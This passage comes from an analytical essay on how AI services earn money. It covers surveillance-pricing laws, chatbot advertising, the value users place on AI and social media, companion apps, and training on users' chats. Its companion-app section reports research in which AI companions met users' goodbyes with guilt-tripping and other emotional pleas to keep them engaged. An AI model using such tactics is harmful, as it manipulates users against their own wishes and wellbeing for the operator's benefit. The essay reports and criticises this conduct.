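| Seattle | Bans the practice | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Bans the practice online and in shops, with fines of up to $1,000 per transaction | Passed on 12 November 2026; awaiting the mayor |

News coverage tends to call all of these measures bans, but of the three state bans that governors have signed, only Maryland's is in force. ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) confirms that New Jersey's governor signed hers in July, but its main rule will not take effect for a year. New York's governor has had longer to consider the One Fair Price Act but has not signed it, and Smalley reports that its supporters worry she will weaken it if she does.

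New York City's council voted 44 to 5 to ban surveillance pricing. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote, but *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, by the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), still urged him to sign the bill. Under the city's charter, a bill becomes law if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days.

Several of these laws wouldn't apply to an AI tutor. Maryland and New Jersey restrict the pricing of food and household goods, which makes sense if the main concern is basic needs. An operator that sold the tutor to a New Yorker at a personalised price would already have to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". From next July, it might have to give a Connecticut buyer a different notice, saying that it had used her data to increase the price.

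Connecticut's wording is more useful to the buyer than New York's. In New York, the $50 buyer and the $10 buyer get the same notice, though the first pays $49 and the second $9. Neither state's notice includes the prices other buyers pay.

All the bans also have to deal with discounts, which may be the hardest part to enforce. Suppose the operator announces a list price of $50 and then sends the five buyers personal discounts of $41, $31, $21, $11 and $1. They pay the same $9 to $49 as before, but nobody has paid more than the list price, so a law that forbids only increases could miss this. New Jersey allows discounts only if the seller publishes who qualifies and offers them to everyone who does. That would permit a student discount but not one based on a secret estimate of what each person will pay. New York City's bill likewise allows loyalty schemes and discounts for veterans and students,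 as long as they are legitimate and transparent.

The only federal proposal is the FTC's draft of 19 August. The agency can't ban personalised pricing outright, but it proposes to treat it as probably deceptive or unfair if consumers would expect everyone to pay the same and the seller doesn't tell them otherwise. The seller would have to disclose that the price is personal, what it depends on, and what types of data went into it. Calling a price "specially selected" would not be enough. The FTC (2026) took comments on the draft until 25 September, and even a final version would not be binding.

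The FTC reasons that people who know about a personalised price can respond, for example by browsing privately or going to another shop. Disclosure therefore answers the complaint that the $50 buyer didn't know what she was agreeing to. It does less for someone who has nowhere else to go, like the captain without an anchor, who would gain nothing from a notice that the price reflected his distress. The FTC declined to say whether a personalised price can be unfair when the seller has disclosed everything.

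## Attention as payment

A notice about personalised prices doesn't help someone who pays no money. Free users of a chatbot give their attention to advertisements instead, and an operator can get more from them by showing more advertisements per minute or by getting them to stay longer. Longer stays are harder to judge, because a user who stays longer than she meant to may still be glad the service exists.

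### Which assistants carry advertisements

Advertising in ChatGPT has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put its advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, less than 200 days after the launch. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October.

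OpenAI labels the ads, keeps them apart from the answers and states that they don't influence what ChatGPT tells people. Under the terms of its first test, it showed no ads to users it believed to be under 18, and none near topics such as health or politics. The first ads appeared below the answers. In October, OpenAI began testing others that appear while the user waits for a reply (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*).

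Google sells advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. In late October, it extended them to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Google said in January that it had no current plans for advertisements in its separate Gemini app, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). But *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reported on 5 December that a Google DeepMind job advert points to a system that would choose advertisements based on what users say to Gemini, though the system has no launch date.

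Some AI companies have rejected advertising. Perplexity, an AI search company, tried advertisements in 2024 but was phasing them out by early 2026 because it feared losing users' trust. Anthropic has never shown advertisements in Claude. Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, mostly sell subscriptions and extras, though some also show advertisements to free users.

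Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what advertising does to a chatbot. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even advertisements kept separate from the answers reward the company for keeping people longer and bringing them back more often, whereas the most useful conversation might be a short one. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT".

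OpenAI could keep that promise and still earn more when people ask more questions, since each answer is another place for an advertisement. Under a flat subscription, every extra message costs the operator money, although the operator still wants the subscriber to renew.

*Advertising Will Change AI*, from the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic, goes further than Anthropic. It argues that the advertiser becomes a second customer, the one with the real money, and that developers will start to optimise their users for advertisers. That seems premature for OpenAI, which still makes most of its money from subscriptions and business customers, but the incentive grows as advertising does.

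People with less money may give more of their attention to advertisements. Emma Lurie and three colleagues ran 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts representing users from neighbourhoods with different incomes. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the odds of getting an advertisement fell by 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income. If that held across the whole range, an account from a neighbourhood $50,000 richer would have had a little over a third of the odds. The researchers couldn't tell why, and they did not find that OpenAI was targeting poorer people. They collected 3,602 advertisements in more than 127,000 conversations, or fewer than three per hundred conversations.

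### How much users gain

A billion dollars a year is about a dollar for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. Many of them don't see advertisements, so the figure is higher for those who do, but it is still small compared with what people seem to get from the service.

Economists can't infer the value of a free service from its price, so they ask how much money people would accept to give it up. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) asked Americans to choose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum. They estimated Facebook's value to users from the share who accepted each sum. To encourage honest answers, they enforced the choices of about one participant in 200. The median user wanted $48 for the month in 2016 and $38 in 2017.

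The same paper reports hypothetical choices about whole categories of service. The median American wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year, $8,400 to give up email and $320 to give up social media.

Collis and Brynjolfsson later applied the method to generative AI. In a *Wall Street Journal* article (2025), they estimated that American users would want $98 on average to go without it for a month. Multiplying that by 82 million users and twelve months gives about $97 billion for 2024. Stanford University's *AI Index* (2026) put the annual value at $172 billion by early 2026.

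These figures measure users' gain after subtracting the drawbacks they notice. Someone who gives up a chatbot also gets back the time she spent on it and no longer sees its advertisements, so she should ask for less compensation if those bother her. But the 2024 estimate predates advertisements in ChatGPT.

The $98 figure can mislead because it is what people want for giving up every generative AI tool. Someone who could switch to a rival would want much less to give up ChatGPT alone, and that smaller sum is what she gains from dealing with OpenAI. A few people who ask for enormous amounts can also inflate the average.

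A more serious problem is that people ask much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Cass Sunstein (2020), in *Valuing Facebook*, found that the median user would pay $1 a month to use Facebook but wanted $59 a month to stop. Part of the gap may be protest by people who resent being asked to pay for something that has always been free. But the gap leaves two very different reservation prices for the same user, and so two very different estimates of her surplus.

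How much money people want for giving up a service also depends on whether they have recently gone without it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, and participants reported being slightly happier. Afterwards they used Facebook 22% less than the comparison group and wanted up to 14% less money to stay off it. So people had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook, though most still valued it highly.

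### Users who would rather the product did not exist

All these studies measured what one person would lose by leaving while everyone else stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth asked more than 1,000 American college students about that case and about one in which others left too.

They first asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Then they asked how much students would pay, or want to be paid, for all participants at their university, including themselves, to deactivate. The answers could lead to real deactivations and payments.

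| Average user's valuation, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount she would pay for everyone to leave, herself included | $28 | $10 |
| Share of users for whom the product's existence is a net loss | 64% | 48% |

Using TikTok leaves a user $59 better off than quitting while her friends stay. But she would be $28 better off still if nobody used it. So being the only one to leave is $87 worse for her than everyone leaving. Much of that difference seems to be fear of missing out.

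The no-deal baseline therefore has the same weakness as the traveller's price for her phone after a burglary. It measures the user's gain from a position that is already bad, and here TikTok itself helped to make it bad. Compared with a world in which TikTok had never existed, she is worse off.

This also affects the nonworseness claim, which requires that the deal harm nobody else. Each student who joins makes things slightly worse for those who haven't. Ferguson observed that third parties have the complaint, not the buyer. But here nearly every user is also a third party to everyone else's deal. The operator is a party to all of these deals, so it can't easily answer a user's complaint by saying that the harm came from deals with other people.

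The study covered only students at one university and a four-week shutdown, and people might feel quite differently about a longer or wider one. They may also find it easier to say they want everyone off TikTok when they don't expect it to happen.

Chatbots may be less of a trap, because most people use them alone and wouldn't be cut off from their friends by quitting. But a student whose classmates all use an AI tutor could still be trapped, since she may need one just to keep her place in a class graded on a curve. If all the students would prefer that nobody used the tutor, each could still truthfully report a large gain from it, even though it leaves the class as a whole worse off. By contrast, a blind user whose assistant reads her letters gains whether or not anyone else has one.

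### Habit and self-control

Someone may spend more time on a service than she wants, even if she would miss it and doesn't mind others having it. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tried to measure how much of people's phone use is more than they want.

They recruited about 2,000 Americans with Android phones and recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants, chosen at random, earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their daily use over about three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they still used their phones 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. If they had been responding only to the money, their use would have returned to its earlier level once the payments stopped,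 so some of that use must have been habit.

Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for themselves, with no payment for sticking to them. In this group, 78% set limits that stopped them from doing what they wanted, which people who didn't need help with self-control would have had no reason to do. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, for the rest of the experiment.

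From these results and a model of how people plan, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the use they studied, or about 48 of the 153 minutes participants had been spending on these apps each day. This estimate depends on the model, and people who join a study of phone use may worry about their use more than most. The 22 minutes is a safer estimate of how much use people will give up when they have an easy way to do so.

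Later work suggests that the harm to the average user is small. In 2025, Allcott and colleagues reported a much larger experiment in which people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 American election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. Effects that small could mean that a few people benefited a lot and most hardly noticed.

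None of these experiments involved chatbots. Someone who asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet has a reason to stop once it works, unlike someone scrolling through videos. Companion apps are closer to social media in this respect, because their users have no task to finish.

### Companions

The lonely man who paid $30 a month for his companion's affection got relief from the distress of losing it. It matters a lot whether he gained anything else.

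In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that a session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study, people also felt less lonely after their daily sessions. The main reason seemed to be that they felt heard.

These effects were measured over minutes and days, and longer trials are less encouraging. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

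Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by adjusting the model. In trials with 3,532 people, they varied how strongly an AI system sought a relationship with its user. People found moderately relationship-seeking versions the most appealing and became most attached to them. After a month, participants showed signs of still wanting to come back, but the researchers found no benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

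If that result holds, an AI companion can make each evening feel better without making the user's life less lonely. A user's demand for a large payment to give it up could reflect attachment rather than benefit. The trials did not test people who are housebound or recently bereaved, for whom an hour's relief each night may be worth a lot even if nothing else changes.

The best evidence that companies keep people longer than they want to stay comes from another paper by De Freitas and colleagues, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In about 37% of them, the companion tried to delay the user with an emotional appeal or some other tactic. Some companions made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others hinted at something she would miss, or carried on as if she hadn't said goodbye. One app, designed for wellbeing,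 did none of this, so a companion can be built without these tactics.

The researchers then ran experiments with 3,300 American adults, in which a chatbot used these tactics when participants tried to leave. The most effective tactic produced up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye as a plain farewell did. People hardly ever write again after a plain farewell, so the increase is less dramatic than it sounds. Participants kept talking out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Several tactics also made people more likely to say they felt manipulated and would stop using the app.

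That last finding gives operators a reason to stop, at least if they want to keep customers long-term. But the participants had talked to their chatbot for only a few minutes. Somebody who has talked to a companion for a year might be less annoyed by the plea and find it harder to ignore.

A friend who says "don't go yet" does nothing wrong. When a companion app sends the same message, one difference is who gains from it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes relationships with AI systems as layered, because the company that provides the system shapes what passes between it and the user. People expect friends to care for each other and sellers to look after themselves. A companion app encourages users to expect a friend's care, while its operator acts in its own interest, as a seller would.

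### Philosophers on the attention economy

Clinton Castro and Adam Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, object to the market as a whole. They use the philosopher Debra Satz's account of noxious markets, which looks at four things:

- whether people know what they are agreeing to and can act on it
- whether the market takes advantage of people's vulnerability
- whether it causes extreme harm to individuals
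- whether it causes extreme harm to society

Castro and Pham argue that the trade in attention does badly by these standards. Users can hardly know how much attention they will give up, because they give it a few seconds at a time to a system designed to get more. On this view, a market can be objectionable even if most people in it gain. The argument is stronger for social media than for chatbots, where there is still little evidence that advertising seriously harms society.

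In *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez (2021) argue that it is wrong for companies to addict users to social media because this harms them unjustifiably, in a way that is both demeaning and exploitative. It is demeaning partly because the platform adapts to each user's behaviour, so users, unlike smokers, help to make the product they are addicted to. An AI companion that learned which pleas worked on a particular user would fit this description closely.

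Their argument depends on addiction, though, and most people who stay up too late with a chatbot aren't addicted to it. The argument is also about harm, so if a user gains overall, the company can reply that what it did to her was no worse than selling her a long novel.

In *Kantian Ethics and the Attention Economy* (2024), Timothy Aylsworth and Castro argue that people have a moral duty to protect their autonomy, their capacity to set their own ends and act on them, from their own use of technology. They also think we have duties to protect other people's autonomy. Their view explains why a contented user might still have a problem. But the duty to oneself can sound like blaming the user for something the app's designers worked hard to bring about.

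Some theorists instead treat attention as work. Susser traces this view to the media theorist Dallas Smythe, who described how broadcasters package audiences and sell them to advertisers. Later writers argued that people who spend time online are working for the platform, which keeps the value they create. Susser doesn't build on this view because it relies on Marx's discredited claim that only labour creates value. The idea also fits chatbots badly, since most users would have had the same conversation without any advertiser.

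The usual defence is that users get something good for free. Susser quotes an advertising trade association's view that data-driven advertising lets consumers enjoy free and cheap services. OpenAI makes the same case for ChatGPT, and adds that people who dislike the advertisements can pay for a plan without them. This is a good defence of showing advertisements, because someone who can't afford a subscription gets a tutor in return for seeing advertisements she can ignore. It is a much weaker defence of keeping people online after they have tried to leave, since advertising can fund a free service without doing that.

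### Twenty minutes too long

Suppose a woman talks to a free companion app every evening. She means to stop after 40 minutes but usually stays for an hour, and she loses sleep because of the extra 20 minutes. The app earns 1 cent from advertisements every 20 minutes.

| Part of the evening | Value to her | Operator's income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 20 minutes | $2.00 | 1 cent |
| Next 20 minutes | $0.50 | 1 cent |
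| Last 20 minutes | −$1.00 | 1 cent |
| Whole hour | $1.50 | 3 cents |

She gains $1.50 compared with having no app, but she would have gained $2.50 if she had stopped on time. She loses that dollar so that the operator can gain a cent, whereas an unfair price would have transferred the whole dollar to the operator. Both would be better off if the app showed her slightly more advertising in the first 40 minutes and then let her stop.

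Whether the deal is mutually beneficial depends on what we count as the deal. The whole hour benefits both sides, but the last 20 minutes alone leave her worse off than no deal, so the nonworseness claim doesn't apply to them. Since she can leave at any moment, it seems reasonable to treat those minutes as a separate deal, particularly if she has already said goodbye.

What these positions imply also depends on how the app behaves. In one version, it says goodnight when she does, and she keeps starting new conversations. In the other, it pleads with her to stay. None of these philosophers discusses her case, but their views suggest the following answers to whether the operator wrongs her.

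| Position | The app lets her go | The app pleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonworseness claim, whole hour | No serious wrong | No serious wrong if her consent is valid |
| Ferguson | No | Only if the pleading invalidates her consent |
| Wertheimer | Probably not | Yes, if this is undue pressure |
| Valdman | No | Only if she can't reasonably leave, and then only if the gain is excessive |
| Steiner | No | No |
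| Roemer | Depends on who owns the technology | The same |
| Vrousalis | No | Only if her attachment puts her in the operator's power |
| Malmqvist and Szigeti | No | Only if it subordinates her |
| Goodin | No | Yes, if she depends on this companion |
| Wood | Only if the operator counts on her weak will | Yes |
| Sample | Only if it profits from her loneliness without relieving it | The same, with a stronger case |
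| Castro and Pham | The market may be noxious anyway | The same |
| Bhargava and Velasquez | Only if the app has addicted her | The same |
| Aylsworth and Castro | No, but she should cut back for her own sake | Yes, if it undermines her autonomy |
| The free-service defence | No | No, because she can close the app |

Theories about dividing the gains do no better here than they did with the thirsty hiker, since this woman gets 98% of the surplus from the hour. Valdman's condition has a similar problem, because a cent is not an excessive benefit. With a million users like her, the operator would earn an extra $10,000 a night and the users would lose sleep worth $1 million, but the operator's benefit from each user would still be only a cent.

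Wood's view comes closest to explaining what is wrong with the pleading, which works by using her attachment or guilt. It also explains why the amount hardly matters. It is weaker on the first version, because almost any enjoyable product relies to some extent on people finding it hard to stop.

The baseline for a fair deal is easier to find for attention than for money. The student who paid $90 for her tutor needed a theory of fair prices to say what she had lost, but this woman can compare her evening with the one she had planned.

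But her plan could be mistaken. At ten o'clock she wants to stop at 10:40, at 10:40 she would rather keep talking, and the next morning she may think the conversation was worth being tired for. An operator that always enforced her first decision would treat an intention as a promise. A better test, suggested by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's time limits, is to offer her a limit she can set in advance and change for the following day, and see whether she uses it.

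When a companion app answers a user's goodbye with a plea to stay, the operator can less easily claim that it was only giving her what she wanted, because it has a record of both messages.

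## Personal data in return for a service

That record is also valuable to the operator, which can use it to train its next model or choose advertisements. Data is an unusual thing to exchange, because the user spends no money or extra time and still knows everything she told the companion. But she loses some control over who else knows it and what they do with it, which makes a fair return hard to work out.

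### What happens to a conversation

Most large AI companies train on ordinary users' conversations unless the user objects. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some kept chats indefinitely, and some offered no way to opt out. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (September 2026) listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok as services that use chats by default. Meta's rules varied by country.

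Where companies do let users refuse, it is usually easy for someone who knows the setting exists. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describe the options:

| Service | How to refuse | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Opt out in the settings, or use a temporary chat | OpenAI doesn't train on new conversations |
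| Gemini | Turn off "Keep Activity" | Google doesn't train on future chats unless the user sends feedback; some connected apps stop working |
| Claude | Choose at sign-up or later | Anthropic doesn't train on the chats, and keeps them for 30 days instead of five years |

Opting out doesn't withdraw the data a user has already shared. OpenAI's opt-out covers only new conversations, and Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity. Business customers get better terms from OpenAI, which doesn't train on their data unless they opt in.

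Fewer companies use chats to choose advertisements. OpenAI does so in ChatGPT. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start using conversations with its AI assistant for this purpose that December, though not in the European Union, Britain or South Korea at first. As of May 2026, Google was not using Gemini chats to show people advertisements, and had promised to tell them if that changed.

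### What users get for their training data

Free ChatGPT users who opt out of training get the same service as those who don't, so the service can't be in return for training data. OpenAI points out that sharing content helps make its models more accurate and better at solving users' problems, but people who opt out get the improved models too.

If a user knows this and leaves the setting on, perhaps because she wants the models to improve, OpenAI doesn't exploit her any more than a hospital exploits its volunteers. But a user who has never heard of the setting hasn't decided to give anything. She may have lost very little, but OpenAI can't defend itself with the nonworseness claim, which applies only to deals that both sides consent to.

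The default is the opposite for businesses, which suggests that companies could ask individuals first too. They would probably collect much less data if they did, and their models might improve more slowly.

### Consent or pay

Refusing to let a company use personal data sometimes costs money. In November 2023, Meta told Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union that they could either let it use their data for personalised advertising or pay for a version without advertisements, which cost €9.99 a month on the web.

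Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent must be freely given. In judging whether it is, regulators must take "utmost account" of whether a company makes a service conditional on consent to data processing that the service doesn't need. How much that rules out is open to interpretation. In April 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that large platforms would fail the test in most cases if they offered only Meta's two options, paying a fee or consenting to the use of personal data for targeted advertising. It suggested also offering a free version with advertising that uses less personal data or none.

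A year later, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, for not offering an equivalent service that used less personal data. In December 2025, the Commission announced that Meta would give EU users a choice of less personalised advertising from January 2026. Britain's regulator is more permissive. Its 2025 guidance accepts "consent or pay" if people can consent freely, which depends partly on the size of the fee and the company's power over its users.

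The size of the fee matters because a high one can make consent the only realistic choice. Suppose personalised advertisements earn a platform $3 a month more from each user than ordinary ones would. If the platform charged $3 a month to switch to ordinary ones, it would lose nothing when people refused personalised ones. If it charged $10, the extra $7 would cover no loss and would mainly discourage people from refusing.

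These decisions concern advertising. Google relies mainly on its "legitimate interests" to train models on European users' Gemini chats. This legal basis doesn't require consent, although users may have a right to object.

### Consent when refusing means losing the service

Suppose a surgeon will perform a life-saving operation only if the patient lets him sell her medical records. The operation doesn't require the sale, and she has no good way to refuse. Her consent to the operation is valid, but her consent to the sale is much more doubtful.

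The European rule separates the two in a similar way. A chatbot has to read a question to answer it, but it doesn't have to keep the question for five years or train on it. If a company won't provide the service without the extra permission, how much the user's agreement means depends on how good her alternatives are. A student with three other tutors to choose from can refuse and use one of those. Susser gives the example of someone whose job requires Microsoft Office or Google Docs, who can hardly refuse the data collection that comes with it.

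Information alone wouldn't help that employee, who might read the whole privacy policy and still have to accept it. Most chatbot users, by contrast, could refuse without losing much, but they may not know this. King and colleagues found that OpenAI's rules on chat data were spread over at least six documents.

### Why data sells cheaply

People often say that they value their privacy and then give their data away for very little. This may be because they don't value privacy much, or because, as *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) suggests, other people's data has already revealed most of what theirs would.

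In the model, a platform tries to predict something about each user, such as what she will buy. The information leaked about her is the amount by which the data reduces the platform's average squared error. Some of it leaks from her own data and some from the data of people like her. Withholding her data protects only what the others' data hasn't revealed. The least she will accept for her data is therefore the value she puts on her privacy, multiplied by the extra information that leaks if she sells.

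Suppose two users' characteristics have a correlation of *ρ*, and each user's data would reveal everything about her. Once the first user sells her data, the platform has a share *ρ*² of the information about the second, so the second user's data adds only 1 − *ρ*². If the second user values her privacy at $5 and the correlation is 0.9, the platform already has 81% of the information about her, and she will accept $5 × 0.19, or 95 cents, for her data.

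The same reasoning applies to the first user. If each expects the other to sell, the platform can buy both sets of data for $1.90, although the users value their privacy at $10 in total. Each ends up $4.05 worse off than if neither had sold. But a user who refused on her own would also be $4.05 worse off, because the other's data would reveal information about her. Many students are in the same kind of trap with TikTok, where they stay only because everyone else does.

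Society may still gain if the platform values the information more than the users value their privacy. But suppose that two users are almost identical, and that the platform values full information about each at $10, while one user values her privacy at $5 and the other at $30. The first will sell her data, which reveals nearly everything about the second. The platform gains about $20, and the users lose about $35 worth of privacy. The second user can do almost nothing about it, and could get only pennies for her own data.

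According to Acemoglu and colleagues, competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. They suggest that an intermediary could transform each user's data so that the data no longer reveals anything about other people.

The nonworseness claim applies only to deals that harm nobody else, so it doesn't cover sales like these. Chats can also reveal things about other people directly. A woman who asks a chatbot how to help her brother stop drinking gives the operator her brother's data as well as her own.

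### Two students and $12

Overlap also limits what a company is willing to pay. Suppose one student's chats are worth $10 to a company that is building a tutor, and the chats of two similar students are worth $12 together. The students lose nothing by sharing. Once the company has one student's chats, the other student's chats add only $2. If it pays each of them $2, they get $4 of the $12 and it keeps $8.

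The company can truthfully tell each student that it would lose only $2 without her. But if both refused, it would lose $12. The $8 beyond the two $2 losses is the value of what either student could have supplied alone, so neither gets paid for it.

The company has contributed too, since the chats would be worth nothing without its computers and engineers, so this may be less unfair than it looks. A standard way to share joint gains is the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it would add if the parties joined in a random order. A student adds $10 if she joins second, after the company, $2 if she joins last, and nothing if she joins before the company. Over the six possible orders, that averages $2.33. The students would do better with a data union, in which users bargain as a group, if it split the $12 equally with the company.

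| Method | Each student | Both students | Company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each gets what her chats add | $2.00 | $4.00 | $8.00 |
| Shapley value | $2.33 | $4.67 | $7.33 |
| Data union, equal split | $3.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |

By the Shapley standard, $4 is only slightly too little. The students have a stronger complaint about how the company would set the price. The company would be willing to pay each of them up to $2, but if it makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, as the platform does in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, it can get their chats for pennies.

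A union would prevent that, but it might not last. The company could offer one student $4 to leave. She would get more than the union's $3, and the company would keep $6 from her chats, as much as under the union's deal. It could then buy the other student's chats for less than $2. The overlap that makes data cheap also makes a data strike easy to break. With millions of users, most of them would have to join before the company noticed a difference. They would also have to make it stop using the data it already has, and an opt-out that covers only new conversations wouldn't do that.

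### Users as workers

Jaron Lanier, and later Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, proposed that companies pay for data much as they pay for work. The comparison seems strained for most chats, since someone who asks how long to boil rice isn't working for OpenAI. But a doctor who corrects a chatbot's mistake about a dose may be doing work the company would otherwise pay an expert to do. If the company trains on her correction, she has helped to make the product, like the baker in Kates's example who used someone else's oven and ingredients.

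Users do resemble workers in their bargaining position, since many users depend on a company that can easily do without any one of them. That is a reason to let users organise, whether or not chatting counts as work.

Karl Marx thought workers sell their labour because they own no land or machines and have no other way to live. *Surveillance Capitalism* applies this to the business of collecting, analysing and selling data about a product's users, which Shoshana Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism. On this account, people need a social life and can hardly have one without the big platforms, so they sell their data to get access. They are better off than they would be without the platforms. But their friendships and interests become a commodity they don't control, and they would be better off still if they ran the platforms themselves.

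Zuboff thinks the transfer is more like a robbery. A woman who messages her friends isn't trying to produce data, and she would send the same messages if nobody collected any. *Surveillance Capitalism* replies that she made a trade when she opened her account, because she let the company collect data on whatever she did afterwards. The disagreement affects what the law can achieve. A rule requiring consent would stop the transfer if it is a robbery, but would do little if it is a sale, because people who depend on a platform would agree to it.

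The same paper is sceptical about paying people for their data, because advertisers value data about rich people more and the rich would receive the largest payments. It also accepts that letting users opt out without losing any service would effectively end the exploitation it describes, though not users' dependence on the platforms. OpenAI already lets ChatGPT users opt out of training in this way. The remaining objection is that users are opted in by default. For those who never knew they had a choice, Zuboff's description is more accurate than the idea of a sale.

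Spithoven, in *Consensual Servitude and Virtual Property*, takes a harsher view, based on the economist Thorstein Veblen's idea that one person can own part of another's individuality. He compares users to people who accepted servitude in return for security. He also doubts that paying users would help much, because people who fear social isolation would still have to accept the platforms' terms. His point about dependence is good, but "servitude" seems a poor description of someone who can switch off training in a minute. He treats technology companies' high profits as evidence of exploitation, though a company can also make high profits by providing something people value highly.

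### Power and disrespect

*Exploitation and Surveillance Capitalism* (2025) argues that big data companies exploit people by extracting benefits from dominating them, and that this differs significantly from the exploitation Marxists have traditionally described. If "domination" has Vrousalis's meaning here, a company exploits a user only when she hands over her data because of its power over her.

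That condition would exclude much of the data that AI companies collect. In 2025, Anthropic told users that to keep using Claude they had to choose whether to allow training on their chats, but they could say no. A blind user whose assistant reads her letters would be in a different position if the assistant's operator announced that it would train on them with no opt-out. She would probably accept because she couldn't manage without the assistant, and the operator would be profiting from its power over her.

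Susser follows Zwolinski in defining wrongful exploitation as taking advantage of someone in an unfair or degrading way, and thinks that digital platforms may do either or both. He argues that a platform acts unfairly if it could provide the same benefits on better terms and refuses. A company that trains on chats by default could ask users first, as OpenAI does with businesses. To defend its default, the company would have to argue that asking first would give users a worse product, and it is much better placed than they are to show whether that is true.

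Degradation depends more on what a user has revealed. A company that trains on a question about rice degrades nobody. But if a man tells a chatbot that his wife has left him, and the operator uses this to sell him a dating subscription, he may find that degrading even if the subscription is good value. Susser draws here on Wood, whose view explains better than any theory of fair prices why some uses of data seem much worse than others.

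### Are advertisers the ones who pay too much?

The accounts of data collection discussed so far assume that companies gain at users' expense. In Zuboff's account, personal data helps advertisers predict what people will do and steer them towards buying things, so money moves from ordinary people to advertisers, and technology companies take a share.

According to Susser, Tim Hwang reverses this, arguing that technology companies exploit advertisers and that users benefit. Hwang says targeted advertising mostly doesn't work, because the predictions are largely wrong and the advertisements seldom get anyone to buy anything. Users meanwhile enjoy free services that advertisers pay for. If a shop spends $5 on advertisements that bring in only $1 of profit, its $4 loss helps to fund someone else's free chatbot.

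The companies can profit from advertisers rather than at users' expense. But calling the advertisers exploited seems too strong unless the companies have misled them, since a business can test its advertisements and stop buying them. Users may also bear some of the cost of advertising if shops raise their prices to pay for it.

Even if Hwang is right that personal data is worth little for advertising, a user can still object to a company collecting hers. A company that collects her medical worries to make useless predictions has invaded her privacy as much as one whose predictions are accurate. His argument also doesn't apply to data used to train models, because better models are valuable to AI companies whether or not anyone clicks on an advertisement.

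### Many small losses

Suppose a company's use of personal data costs each user $1 a year more than it should, and the company has a billion users. Together they lose $1 billion a year, but hardly any of them would think it worth spending an afternoon to complain about $1.

Whether this is a serious wrong depends on whether taking the dollar was wrong. The number of people affected can make a wrong more serious. A bank clerk who moves one cent out of each of a million accounts has stolen $10,000, and it is no defence that nobody will miss a cent. But if every user had validly agreed to the loss, then on Ferguson's view the company would have wronged none of them, and a billion such deals would be no worse than one. This matters for default settings, because a company that relies on users not noticing them has weak grounds for saying that they agreed.

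Small losses can also build up for one person. The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but together they take all the villagers' lunches. Someone who uses dozens of apps may be in a similar position, since each company can say that it knows very little about her.

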